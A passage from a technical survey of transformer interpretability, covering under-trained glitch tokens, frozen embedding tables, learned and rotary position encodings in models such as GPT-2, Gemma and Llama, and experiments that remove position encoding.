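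Land and Bartolo could compare these indicators with actual token counts for OLMo, an open model with public training data. The indicators correlated strongly with the counts over the whole range of frequencies. A test of all 49,575 eligible tokens found 191 that met the criterion, 175 of which were already on the 2% shortlist.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed among the candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
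| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

The table shows that the problem comes from a mismatch between the tokenizer and the training data. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer and has very few such tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has many more. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed case in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although both models use GPT-2's tokenizer.

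The length of a token's embedding means different things in different models. In models with separate input and output tables, a very short input embedding suggests that the token almost never appeared in training. In GPT-2, which uses one table for both, rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings. One of the 20 longest belongs to "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", apparently a fragment of code from an online store.

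Other detectors use more than one row at a time. Li et al. (2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* and built a detector that searches for clusters of them in embedding space. *GlitchProber* (2024) instead uses attention patterns and feed-forward activity, and partly repairs the behaviour by adjusting activations in the middle layers. *GlitchPatch* (2026) is a repair method that splits the text into different tokens without changing the model's weights.

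### Models with a meaningless lookup table

A trained embedding table may contain meaning that the model doesn't need to have there. Bochkov (2025) tested this in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* by training models whose token embeddings were meaningless and never changed. Bochkov drew each token as a small black-and-white image, compressed the image into a vector, and froze the table of vectors. The models still learned to produce coherent text. A model with a frozen table of random noise also learned, though 5 to 10 times more slowly.

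Bochkov makes the stronger claim that frozen tables improve reasoning. The evidence is that a model with a frozen table scored 22.29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, while a model with a trainable table scored 11.37%. Guessing would score 25%, so both models did worse than chance, and the gap is not evidence of better reasoning.

*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026) describes later, more careful experiments. Bochkov gave every token a number, wrote it as 16 binary digits, and repeated the digits to fill the vector. Tokens 6 and 7 therefore differ in only one of the 16 digits, whatever they mean. Over three training runs per design, models with about 0.5 billion parameters averaged a perplexity of 2.36 with these codes and 2.44 with a learned table. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower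 is better. Runs of the same design varied by more than that difference, and Bochkov doesn't claim that the codes are superior.

A larger comparison favours the learned table. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained five models of 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion predictions each, four of them with variants of the binary code. HellaSwag tests models on finding the most likely continuation of a description, PIQA on questions about everyday physical tasks, and LAMBADA on predicting the last word of a passage.

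| Test | Guessing | Four fixed-code models | Learned table |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 51.4–53.3% | 57.8% |
| PIQA | 50% | 70.5–71.5% | 72.7% |
| LAMBADA | near 0% | 42.3–44.5% | 47.7% |

The model with a learned table had already scored 54.2% on HellaSwag after 48 billion predictions, which was higher than the final scores of the other four. Its extra parameters don't seem to fully explain this lead, because one of the fixed-code models had an additional layer that made up about two-thirds of the difference in parameters and still scored lower. But Bochkov trained each of these large models only once, so the smaller gaps in score could be due to chance.

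The codes also carry a little information about token frequency. Byte-pair encoding usually numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so common tokens tend to have low numbers, and the leading binary digits partly reflect this. One of the four models used a code that mixes the digits together. It scored slightly lower than the model with the plain code on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, but the difference is too small to draw a conclusion from one run.

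All of these binary-code models still have learned token vectors, because they keep a trained output table with a row for every token. But they show that the input table can do little more than identify tokens, with later layers supplying the meaning. A learned input table seems to help by providing some of that meaning from the start. If "dog" and "cat" have similar rows in a trained table, training put that similarity there, but the model might have worked even if the similarity had first appeared a layer or two later.

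### The helix in GPT-2's position table

GPT-2's position table has one row for each of 1,024 positions, so the model can't handle longer texts. Principal component analysis, a standard way to examine such a table, finds the directions in which the rows vary most. In GPT-2 small, three directions account for about 90% of the variance. Plotted along those three, the rows form a helix that winds steadily from the first position to the last.

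Training produced this helix from random starting values, and it resembles the sine and cosine waves of the 2017 model. Like those waves, a helix lets one fixed map turn the vector for any position into the vector for its neighbour. A straight line would also have this property, but it would need very long vectors to keep 1,024 positions apart, and layer normalisation removes differences in length. That may be why the positions form a helix instead, but this is only a plausible guess.

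BERT and ALBERT, two older Google models that read text in both directions, learned something similar. Wennberg and Henter studied 12 versions of these models in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (2024). In one small ALBERT model, 4 of 128 directions account for half the variance of the position embeddings, compared with 39 for the word embeddings. The main directions come in pairs, like a sine and a cosine, and the strongest frequencies complete 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over 512 positions.

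The first and last ALBERT position vectors fall outside the pattern because each of those positions always holds the same special token. The model therefore only ever uses the sum of that token's vector and the position vector. Adding any vector to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged, so the position vector by itself is arbitrary. GPT-2's first and last position vectors are also outliers, but this explanation doesn't cover the last one, since any token can appear there.

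The shape of learned position tables varies between models. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) compared the cosine similarity of position vectors at different distances. In GPT-2, the similarity rises and falls in regular waves as distance grows. Meta's OPT model with 350 million parameters has such waves, but the 125-million-parameter version and the larger ones do not. The smaller versions of Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific papers, also have waves, but in the version with 6.7 billion parameters the similarity mostly falls with distance. Training data matters too, since GPT-2-style models trained on Python code have different patterns again.

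Luo and Love think the waves are unlikely to reflect the typical length of a sentence or paragraph, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. They leave open whether the waves help the models or are an accident of training.

### How position and token vectors share the space

GPT-2 small adds a position vector to each token vector, and both remain largely readable in the sum because the two kinds of vector lie in mostly different directions. About 30 directions capture nearly all of the position table, and token embeddings vary little in most of them. Without this separation, "dog" at position 3 could give almost the same sum as "tax" at position 6, and no later layer could distinguish them.

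The separation is visible even in single components. The position vectors are concentrated in roughly 40 of the 768 components. Token embeddings vary less in those components than in the others, but their average there is not zero. That average probably explains why, despite the separation, the main position directions overlap slightly with the strongest direction of the token table, which is close to the average token vector. The average adds the same offset to every token, so it does little harm.

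The weights that follow the embeddings are consistent with this arrangement. In GPT-2 small, the first feed-forward layer responds strongly to the main token directions and hardly at all to the main position directions, while the first layer's query and key matrices respond to both. A head can therefore treat the word–word and position–position terms in the four-term formula for the attention score more or less independently.

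### Splitting hidden vectors into parts

Only the vectors that enter the first layer are a plain sum of token and position embeddings. To look for position in deeper layers, Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used averages. They ran thousands of texts of equal length through a model and split each hidden vector at a given layer into four parts:

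h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here c is the text and t is the position. The mean μ is the average of all the vectors. The position part pos(t) is the average at position t over all texts, minus μ. The context part ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The remainder is the original vector minus μ, pos(t) and ctx(c).

Suppose two texts have two tokens each, and one component of the hidden vector has the values 5 and 9 in text A and 1 and 7 in text B. The mean of all four values is 5.5. The second position averages 8, so its position part is 2.5. Text A averages 7, so its context part is 1.5. For the second token of text A, the mean and these two parts add up to 9.5. The actual value is 9, so the remainder is −0.5.

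In GPT-2, the position parts form a smooth spiral in most layers, not just at the input. Simple copying along the residual stream doesn't explain this, because the hidden vectors before and after the first layer are nearly at right angles. The context parts cluster by document. On web text, the average cosine similarity is 0.44 between context parts in the same cluster and 0.10 between those in different clusters.

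Song and Zhong also measured the size of the position part relative to the hidden vectors after subtracting the mean. On the same web text, this ratio averages 0.84 across layers in GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding. The measure compares the strongest direction in each set of vectors, so 0.84 doesn't mean that 84% of a GPT-2 vector is about position, but the difference between the models is still large. Llama 2's small position part must have come through attention.

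The paper describes the position and context parts as nearly orthogonal in general, but its figures support this much better for GPT-2 than for Llama 2. The measured overlap is about 0.05 or less in GPT-2. In Llama 2 it is 0.19 to 0.32, above the roughly 0.1 reported for random vectors.

The split also leaves out much of what a reader would want to know. The context part is the same at every position in a text, so it can indicate that the text is about pets but not that the current word is "dog". Information about particular words is in the remainder, along with any interaction between word, position and context. Song and Zhong note that the remainder is not negligible but leave it mostly unstudied.

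### Blurring the position table

The helix suggests how GPT-2's previous-token heads might work. These heads attend mainly to the token one place back, and copying text requires information about which token came just before another. A previous-token head could take the vector for position 57, move one step back along the helix, and attend to the token whose position vector matches.

GPT-2 small can work without a separate vector for each position. If we replace each block of ten neighbouring rows in the position embedding table with their average, ten consecutive positions share one vector, and the table no longer distinguishes position 56 from position 57. The model's output hardly changes. Given a text that repeats an earlier phrase, it still predicts the right next word with about 99% probability. Its performance starts to break down only with blocks of about 50 to 100 rows.

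The clearest previous-token head is head 11 in layer 4, counting from 0. It normally gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens together, and its attention pattern is nearly identical with the blurred table.

The head gets the order of nearby tokens from the causal mask instead. Some heads in the earliest layers spread their attention over all previous tokens, which leaves a trace of position in the residual stream. Slightly later heads, such as head 2 in layer 2, turn this trace into a rough preference for the previous token. Their attention scores rise gradually with position. Suppose the current token is at position 57 and positions 55 to 58 would score 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mask removes position 58. The head also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, which takes position 57 from 4 to, say, 0. Position 56, the previous token,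 now has the highest score. Head 11 in layer 4 then combines the signals from several such heads into a much sharper one.

Two further interventions support this account. Preventing every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts head 11's attention pattern, even though the position table is intact. Blurring the position information that has built up in the residual stream badly damages head 2 in layer 2 when done just before that head. The same blurring just before head 11 has little effect, because the earlier heads have already used the information. The account also explains why head 11 works less well when the same word occurs twice in a row, since the earlier heads then lower the previous token's score too.

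So a model does not necessarily rely on a regular, striking structure in its weights for a given task. But the result does not show that GPT-2 ignores the helix, because averages of ten neighbouring rows still lie close to the same curve and lose only the fine detail. The breakdown with larger blocks suggests that the model does use approximate position. The evidence comes from one small model, and mostly from a handful of its heads.

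Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek use rotary encoding, as Luo and Love note, so they have no position table to plot or blur. To find out what such models have learned about position, researchers have to examine their query and key matrices and the attention patterns these produce.

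## How attention heads in trained models use rotary encoding

The angles in rotary encoding are fixed, but training can change how much each one affects a head's score. The score is a sum of contributions from pairs of components, each of which rotates at its own frequency. A pair whose query and key components are close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum, however it rotates. The lengths of the pairs therefore give a first idea of which frequencies a trained model uses.

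### Frequency use in Gemma 7B

In Gemma 7B, each query and key has 256 components, which rotary encoding groups into 128 pairs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a pair can't raise or lower the attention score by more than the length of its query part times the length of its key part. Barbero and colleagues measured these lengths while running ten Shakespeare quotations through the model, and averaged them over the 16 heads in each layer.

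In every layer the slow pairs were much longer on average than the fast ones, which had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which don't rotate, didn't show this pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause. The distribution hardly changed for prompts in Italian, Chinese, Python or arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar distribution, although it uses a base of 500,000 instead of 10,000. In both models the long pairs start at a rotation speed of a few ten-thousandths of a radian per token, which suggests that a larger base helps by giving the model more pairs that are slow enough to be useful.

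The lengths are only an upper bound on influence. Two long components at right angles add nothing to the attention score, and a contribution that is the same for every key cancels in the softmax. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the middle frequencies could also matter more than their lengths suggest, because their components are short but not zero.

### Heads that attend by position

Two heads in Gemma's first layer stand out for their use of fast pairs. Head 5 attends from each token to itself, and head 8 attends to the previous token. Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B each have another self-attending head in their last layer. Barbero and colleagues found that heavy use of the fastest pairs was a consistent sign of a positional head.

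Fast pairs suit this job because their contribution is sensitive to small changes in distance. If the fastest pair, which turns 1 radian per token, is perfectly aligned at one distance, moving the key by a single token cuts its contribution to cos 1, or 54% of the maximum. The same move reduces the contribution of an aligned pair that turns 0.0001 radians per token by about five billionths of the maximum.

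In the construction from Barbero and colleagues' proof, the key is a copy of the query rotated by the chosen distance, which is zero for a self-attending head. To test whether Gemma had learned this construction, they compared actual scores with the highest possible scores for queries and keys of the same length. Head 5 reached 70–81% of the maximum for most of the tokens they list, while head 8 reached only 18–45% for the previous token. Random vectors of this size would typically score between about −6% and 6%, so head 8 does align its queries and keys, but it matches the construction much less closely than head 5 does.

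The softmax makes up for the difference. At the last token in the list, head 8 gave the previous token a score of 13.67 and the last token itself 3.08, a gap of 10.6 that gives the previous token about 40,000 times as much weight.

In GPT-2 small, the clearest previous-token head depends on several earlier heads to prepare its signal. Gemma has a previous-token head in its first layer, before any hidden vector contains position information. The purpose of the self-attending heads is less clear, since the residual stream already carries each token's own vector forward. Barbero and colleagues leave this question open and suggest that the self-attention may be a flaw in training.

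### A slow pair that separates BOS from other tokens

One Gemma head uses both ends of the frequency range. A token that follows an apostrophe, such as the "m" in "I'm", attends to the apostrophe, and other tokens attend to BOS.

One of the slowest pairs produces this default. It rotates about 0.0002 radians per token, or roughly a quarter turn over Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens. In this pair, all tokens except BOS have nearly the same query, (−4.1, 11.3), and nearly the same key. Values in the last column have been divided by √256 = 16, as the attention formula requires.

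| Token attended to | Key in this pair | Query·key | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | (11.2, −3.5) | −85.5 | −5.3 |
| BOS | (−2.5, 1.3) | +24.9 | +1.6 |

This pair alone raises BOS's score 6.9 points above that of any ordinary token, which gives it about 1,000 times the attention weight. The fast pairs can reverse that lead, for example when an apostrophe is exactly one place back. The apostrophe then scores about 7 in total and BOS about 2, so the apostrophe gets roughly 150 times as much weight. The other tokens score between about 0 and −12.

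The table ignores rotation, so it is accurate only for nearby tokens. With the same vectors, the dot product for BOS would be about +21 at a distance of 8,000 tokens and would turn negative at about 11,000. The mechanism should therefore work throughout the context Gemma was built for, but not in arbitrarily long texts. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair can't reliably pick out its target if the text is long enough.

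"Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?" describes slow pairs as channels for semantic information. The apostrophe head is good evidence that a slow pair can respond to which token is present, almost regardless of distance. But here the pair only distinguishes BOS from all other tokens, which is much less than distinguishing word meanings.

A single frequency can also carry both positional and semantic information, so the two kinds don't divide strictly by frequency. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) expresses each dimension pair's contribution to the attention score as the product of the query and key lengths in that pair and the cosine of an angle. The angle depends on the distance between the tokens and on the directions of the query and key before rotation, which come from the tokens themselves. If a pair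 rotates by 0.1 radians per token, replacing a word with one that shifts the key's direction by 0.3 radians moves the distance of strongest response by three tokens.

### Positional and symbolic behaviour

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines positional and symbolic behaviour by what happens to a head's attention scores when earlier tokens change places. The head acts positionally if the score at each place stays the same whichever token is there, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. It can do both only if it gives all those tokens the same score.

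One study tested all heads of Gemma 2 2B on a text with 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's colour. It swapped two sentences at a time and measured the average attention to each position before and after the swap. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of measurements. The symbolic score is the same similarity, calculated after exchanging the pre-swap attention values at the two swapped positions.

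The symbolic and positional scores are easier to interpret relative to each other than on their own. Suppose a head gives two sentences average weights of 0.06 and 0.02, and each sentence keeps its weight when the two swap places. The head is perfectly symbolic and gets a symbolic score of 1, but its positional score is still 0.6.

Early layers tended to be more positional and late layers more symbolic. When Urrutia and colleagues scored each frequency separately, slowly rotating pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. Head 0 in layer 12 behaved both ways, at different frequencies. The balance also shifted with where the sentence in question appeared, so "positional" and "symbolic" work better as descriptions of how a head behaves on a given input than as fixed types of head.

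The fastest pairs had high scores for both, which means attention was nearly uniform. This seems to conflict with Gemma 7B, where the positional heads rely on the fastest pairs. The measurement may explain some of the conflict, because Urrutia and colleagues average attention over whole sentences of about six tokens. The fastest pair completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, so averaging would largely cancel its preference for one token over its neighbour.

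One test of whether frequency affects performance used one-layer models with a single head and a single frequency. In the index task, the last token is a number and the model has to output the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, the model has to find the entry that matches the last symbol, wherever it is. Models restricted to slow rotation did badly on the index task, and models restricted to fast rotation did badly on the retrieval task. A third task, finding the most recent of several matching entries, requires both abilities. A single frequency wasn't enough, but a head with one unrotated pair of dimensions and one suitably slow pair could solve it.

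The index task also shows why faster rotation isn't always better for distinguishing positions. If a pair turns one radian per token, a token 44 places from the target gets 99.98% of the target's score, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. These experiments show what such small models can learn with a given frequency. Urrutia and colleagues did not change the frequencies of the finished Gemma model, so they found only a correlation between frequency and behaviour in Gemma.

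A measurement that requires no text gives similar evidence. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, calculates how much rotation changes the product of a head's query and key matrices, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with low values were more likely to be induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", they help predict "B", which requires matching content over any distance. The rank correlations ranged from −0.55 to −0.74, and in every model the ten strongest induction heads had values in the lowest 30%. Bento stresses that the number measures a head's capacity to respond to position, which the head may not use on a given text.

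### Measuring absolute position

Rotary scores depend only on distance as long as the queries and keys themselves contain no position information. As the formulas showed, the causal mask and a fixed first token can add this information to them. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of it reaches the attention scores of trained models.

For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of positions and fitted two regressions to the scores. The first gives every distance its own free value, so it can fit any pattern that depends only on distance, including the waves that rotation produces. A straight line would fit those waves badly, and the error could look like an effect of absolute position. The second regression adds the query and key positions as predictors, and ΔR² is the resulting increase in the share of variance explained. Because the first regression already accounts for the difference between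 the two positions, the second adds only one straight-line trend along the text, so ΔR² can miss more complicated effects.

The measurements used 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, run through three models with and without the causal mask. Llama's peak comes from its 1-billion-parameter version, and its averages come from the 3-billion-parameter version.

| Model | Highest ΔR² in any head | Average ΔR² | Average without mask | Share left |
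|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.11 | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 12% |

Absolute position accounts for up to 24% of the variance in one head's scores, but less than 2% in the average head. In Llama, this average was about the same for random tokens as for natural text, so it doesn't depend on the subject matter.

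Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappears when the mask is removed to the softmax denominator, which has more terms later in the text. They attribute the rest to position information in the residual stream. This split assumes that the two parts add up, which they call approximate because removing the mask also changes the hidden vectors throughout the model.

A more basic problem is that the split doesn't separate two independent sources. ΔR² describes scores before the softmax, so the denominator in the same layer can't affect it. The mask can influence these scores only by changing the hidden vectors that earlier layers produce, and that influence travels through the residual stream. The experiment is still good evidence that most of the measured effect depends on the mask.

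The percentages are also uncertain. Ruscio and colleagues report that about 50–90% of the effect in Mistral survives without the mask when analyzed layer by layer, but only 12% survives overall. An overall share can't be lower than the share in every layer, so the two results can't describe the same measurement. The figures for Llama and Qwen have the same problem.

A model trained without a causal mask provides some independent evidence for the mask's role. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trained probes to recover absolute position from NeoBERT, a model in which each token can attend to the whole text. With rotary encoding, the probes explained 6–32% of the variance in position, depending on the layer, compared with 99% in the early layers with absolute position embeddings.

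### The first few tokens and position 0

The effect in rotary decoders is strongest at the start of the text. In Llama 3.2 3B, ΔR² is 0.296 for queries at positions 0 to 4, 0.080 at positions 5 to 11, and 0.003 beyond position 200. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this to the denominator, which changes most when it has few terms.

Another possible explanation is the BOS token. Among the first five positions, BOS is the key in five of the 15 permitted query-key pairs, while for a query at position 200 it is only one of 201 keys. If many heads score BOS very differently from other tokens, as Gemma's apostrophe head does, that alone could produce a large ΔR² at the start.

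Heads in many models give a large share of their attention to one token, called an attention sink. Ruscio and colleagues moved the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) to position 8 in Llama and Mistral, and a strong sink appeared there. In some heads, it received up to 92% of the attention from later positions in Llama and up to 94% in Mistral. Position 0 still received up to 59% in Llama, but replacing BOS with an uncommon token reduced that to below 5%. The sink in these models therefore depends heavily on the token as well as its position. Qwen adds no BOS, and whatever token comes first becomes the sink.

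Attention sinks don't seem to collect a summary of the text. Probes trained on the vectors at the positions with the most attention couldn't identify the topic of a passage better than chance. Position 0 couldn't hold such a summary because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. When the BOS token was at position 0, the hidden vector there was identical for all eight prompts tested, as expected, and about 14 times as long as a typical vector later in the text. In Qwen, this vector varies with the first token, whose identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main output direction of two heads.

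Ruscio and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.2 3B uses the constant BOS vector as a reference point for position by replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token. This lowered ΔR² for the first five positions by about 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. But they did this with the causal mask removed, which lets position 0 attend to the whole text, so its vector is no longer fixed by BOS alone. The result supports a role for BOS, but it is harder to judge how large that role is in normal operation.

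Rounding errors also make attention scores depend on absolute position. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) studied rotary encoding in BFloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing only two or three significant digits. Moving a whole text to later positions should leave the scores unchanged, but rounding changes them slightly. The difference comes mostly from the first token and grows with the length of the text. Without that token, the scores still depend only on the distance between tokens.

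### Position differences through the layers

Small differences between vectors can grow as the vectors pass through a model. Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, filled the context of Meta's Llama 4 Scout with 64 copies of the same 2,048-token block. They compared the hidden vector near the end of each copy with the corresponding vector in the first copy. The cosine similarity fell from layer to layer. At the output, the ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same, but their order and probabilities varied between copies.

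The similarity didn't fall steadily with distance from the first copy. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the overlapping waves of rotary encoding, but that is hard to reconcile with their set-up, in which the copies can't attend to one another. The distances within each copy are the same as in the first, so exact rotary encoding would give identical attention weights and hidden vectors.

Something else must therefore have started the divergence, possibly rounding or incomplete isolation of the copies. Huber and colleagues call their analysis correlational, and it uses a single text and model. It is reasonable evidence that position differences can grow with depth and affect the predictions, but the origin of those differences is still unknown.

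### What ablation can establish

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) studied image models with separate rotations for rows and columns, using ablation, which means removing part of a model to see what changes. Without the row rotations, probes could no longer recover the row, but they could recover the column almost as easily as before. Removing the column rotations had the opposite effect. As a control, removing 16 random rotations left both recoverable. These trained models therefore get row and column information from separate rotations.

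In Llama 3.2 1B, Ruscio and colleagues switched off the 52 heads that attend most strongly to the sink, and average ΔR² fell by 8%. Switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. Without that comparison, the 8% drop might be misread as a modest contribution from the sink-attending heads.

A component can matter even if removing it has little effect, because other parts may compensate. When rotations are missing only from the early layers of the image models, later layers can rebuild the position information. An experimenter who looked only at the final output could wrongly conclude that the early layers had contributed nothing.

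Ablation also puts a model in a state that did not occur in training. When Ruscio and colleagues switched off rotation in all three language models, average ΔR² rose to between 2.1 and 3.2 times its normal value. Models trained without rotary encoding might not show the same increase in absolute position in their scores, because the query and key matrices in these models had learned to work with rotation and were not retrained after it was removed. Researchers would have to train a model without rotation to find out what it learns.

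## Training experiments that change or remove position encoding

The cleanest way to find out what position encoding contributes is to train two models that differ only in their encoding and compare them. Most of these comparisons have used small models, and the results depend a good deal on the baseline encoding.

### Language models trained without encoding

Haviv and colleagues trained causal language models with no position encoding and compared them with models that used learned embeddings, sinusoidal embeddings or ALiBi. They didn't test rotary encoding. The table gives perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of English text, for sequences of 1,024 tokens.

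| Parameters | No encoding | Learned | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

The models without encoding perform worst in every row, but only slightly worse than those with learned embeddings. Their perplexity gap to ALiBi shrinks from 11% to 5% as the models grow. In the largest model, though, the gap widens with the length of the text, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048 tokens. In models without a causal mask, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, perplexity was about 4 with any of the three encodings and 147 without one.

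Learned embeddings were the weakest of the three encodings, so matching them is a fairly low standard. The gap is larger against rotary encoding. When Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.86 without encoding and 4.46 with rotary encoding, a difference of 9%. The difference was 3% on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers.

Haviv and colleagues also trained probes to predict each token's position from the hidden vectors. In the model without position encoding, the probes did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle layers they did about as well as in the model with learned embeddings. The predictions became less precise for later tokens, as expected if the signal comes from counting visible tokens.

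To test whether the model uses word order, researchers shuffled the text before a randomly chosen token. The average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. Guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so shuffling removed everything the model normally gains from context. The model depends on word order, but it might need only the order of nearby tokens and make little use of the absolute positions that the probes recovered.

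Zuo and colleagues (2025) found that nearby hidden vectors become similar even in untrained causal models, which provides another source of position information. This happens, for example, when a head attends evenly to independent random vectors. Its outputs after m and n tokens (m < n) are averages that share their first m terms, so their expected cosine similarity is roughly √(m/n). That is 0.995 for 100 and 101 tokens, but only 0.32 for 10 and 100. Later layers could use this similarity as a rough measure of distance.

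### Inputs longer than those in training

Length generalisation means performing well on inputs longer than any in the training data. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* tested it on ten artificial tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and deciding whether a list contains an even number of ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a separate model of about 107 million parameters for each combination of task and encoding, with three runs each. On the tasks whose data they generated, training examples had lengths up to 20 and test examples up to 40.

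Most models were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on. At greater lengths, models without position encoding ranked best on average, with T5's learned biases close behind and ALiBi in the middle. Rotary and sinusoidal encoding did poorly. However, average ranks don't measure how large the differences were, and results from a model trained only to sort digits are weak evidence about a model trained on billions of words.

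Kazemnejad and colleagues then compared attention patterns and found that models without position encoding were most similar to models with T5's biases. They take this as a sign that models without encoding learn relative position in practice. The measure compares only the two most similar heads in each layer, so a layer can score well with one matching pair even if its other heads differ.

### Removing rotary encoding after pretraining

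Position encoding seems to help during training, but models without it seem to work better on longer inputs. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) tried to get both benefits in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. Their method, DroPE, trains a model with rotary encoding, removes the rotation from every layer, and then briefly continues training at the original text length, a phase they call recalibration.

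They first tested DroPE on a model with 494 million parameters, 16 billion training tokens and texts of 1,024 tokens.

| When they removed rotation | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Never | 21.72 |
| After about 14 billion tokens | 21.73 |
| After about 8 billion tokens | 22.42 |
| Before training | 23.77 |

The model caught up within two billion tokens. But recalibration changed the learning rate as well as the encoding, restarting the rate at more than three times its original peak.

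For longer texts, the main alternatives slow down the rotations of a trained rotary model so that the angles stay within the range used in training. NTK scaling does this by raising the base, which affects the slow pairs most. YaRN does not change the fast pairs, slows the slow ones by the full factor, and blends the two treatments for pairs in between.

Gelberg and colleagues compared all these models on texts of twice the training length. They hid four statements, each giving a seven-digit number for a named key, in a collection of essays and asked each model to retrieve the numbers. The table shows success rates in percent.

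| Model | Numbers for several keys | Number for one key | All numbers for a shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary with NTK scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| Rotary with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| No encoding from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| RNoPE-SWA, a mixture of rotary and NoPE | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

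DroPE has the highest score in every column, although its lead over NoPE in the last column is small enough that it could be due to chance. NoPE, which has no position encoding, also scores higher than every scaled rotary model in two of the three columns, which is consistent with the results on the artificial tasks.

They also applied DroPE to existing models, including SmolLM-360M, a small open model trained on 600 billion tokens, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens. After fewer than 5 billion tokens of recalibration, it had regained over 95% of its original performance on six standard benchmarks. It eventually averaged 53.4, slightly above the original 53.1. But the original model got no extra training, and the recalibration data came from a different mix of text, so the small gain may have nothing to do with the encoding.

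On long texts, DroPE's advantage varies a lot with the test. At twice the original length, SmolLM found a single hidden number 75% of the time with DroPE and 48% with YaRN. At eight times the original length, the figures were 52% and 12%. On four tasks from LongBench, a set of question-answering, summarising and coding tests, DroPE averaged 19.4 and the best scaling method 13.9. Over the whole of LongBench, the scores were closer, at 13.8 and 13.1. DroPE seems to help much more with finding one fact in a long text than with long documents in general, at least in a model this small.

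Larger models recalibrated on 20 billion tokens showed a similar advantage on three selected LongBench tasks. SmolLM-1.7B averaged 21.5 with DroPE and 18.5 with the best scaling method. For Llama 2 7B, the respective averages were 26.1 and 21.9.

Gelberg and colleagues call these results zero-shot because the models never train on long texts. However, the researchers multiply the attention scores by a factor tuned on held-out text of the target length. The factor is about 1.29 for the 494-million-parameter model at twice the training length. It sharpens attention, presumably to offset the larger number of tokens that share it.

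### Why rotary encoding might speed training and hinder longer inputs

Gelberg and colleagues attribute the training benefit of position encoding to heads learning more quickly to attend by position. They prove that if a model has no position encoding and all its token embeddings are nearly the same at the start of training, attention stays nearly even throughout the model, and small changes to the query and key matrices hardly affect how much heads favor particular positions. They also measured this sensitivity in untrained models, for heads that attend to the current or previous token. It was higher with rotary encoding than without encoding in every layer, and the difference grew with depth.

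The measurements are better evidence than the proof, because the theorem's bound may be very loose in practice. Random embeddings start out close together only because they are short, and the normalisation before the first attention layer makes both the embeddings and the differences between them about fifty times larger.

Their motivating example, a text of identical tokens, has a similar weakness. Without position encoding, attention over such a text is perfectly even, and the training loss gives the query and key matrices no gradient. A rotary head can attend to the text unevenly, but its output is the same whatever the attention weights are, so the loss gives its query and key matrices no gradient either.

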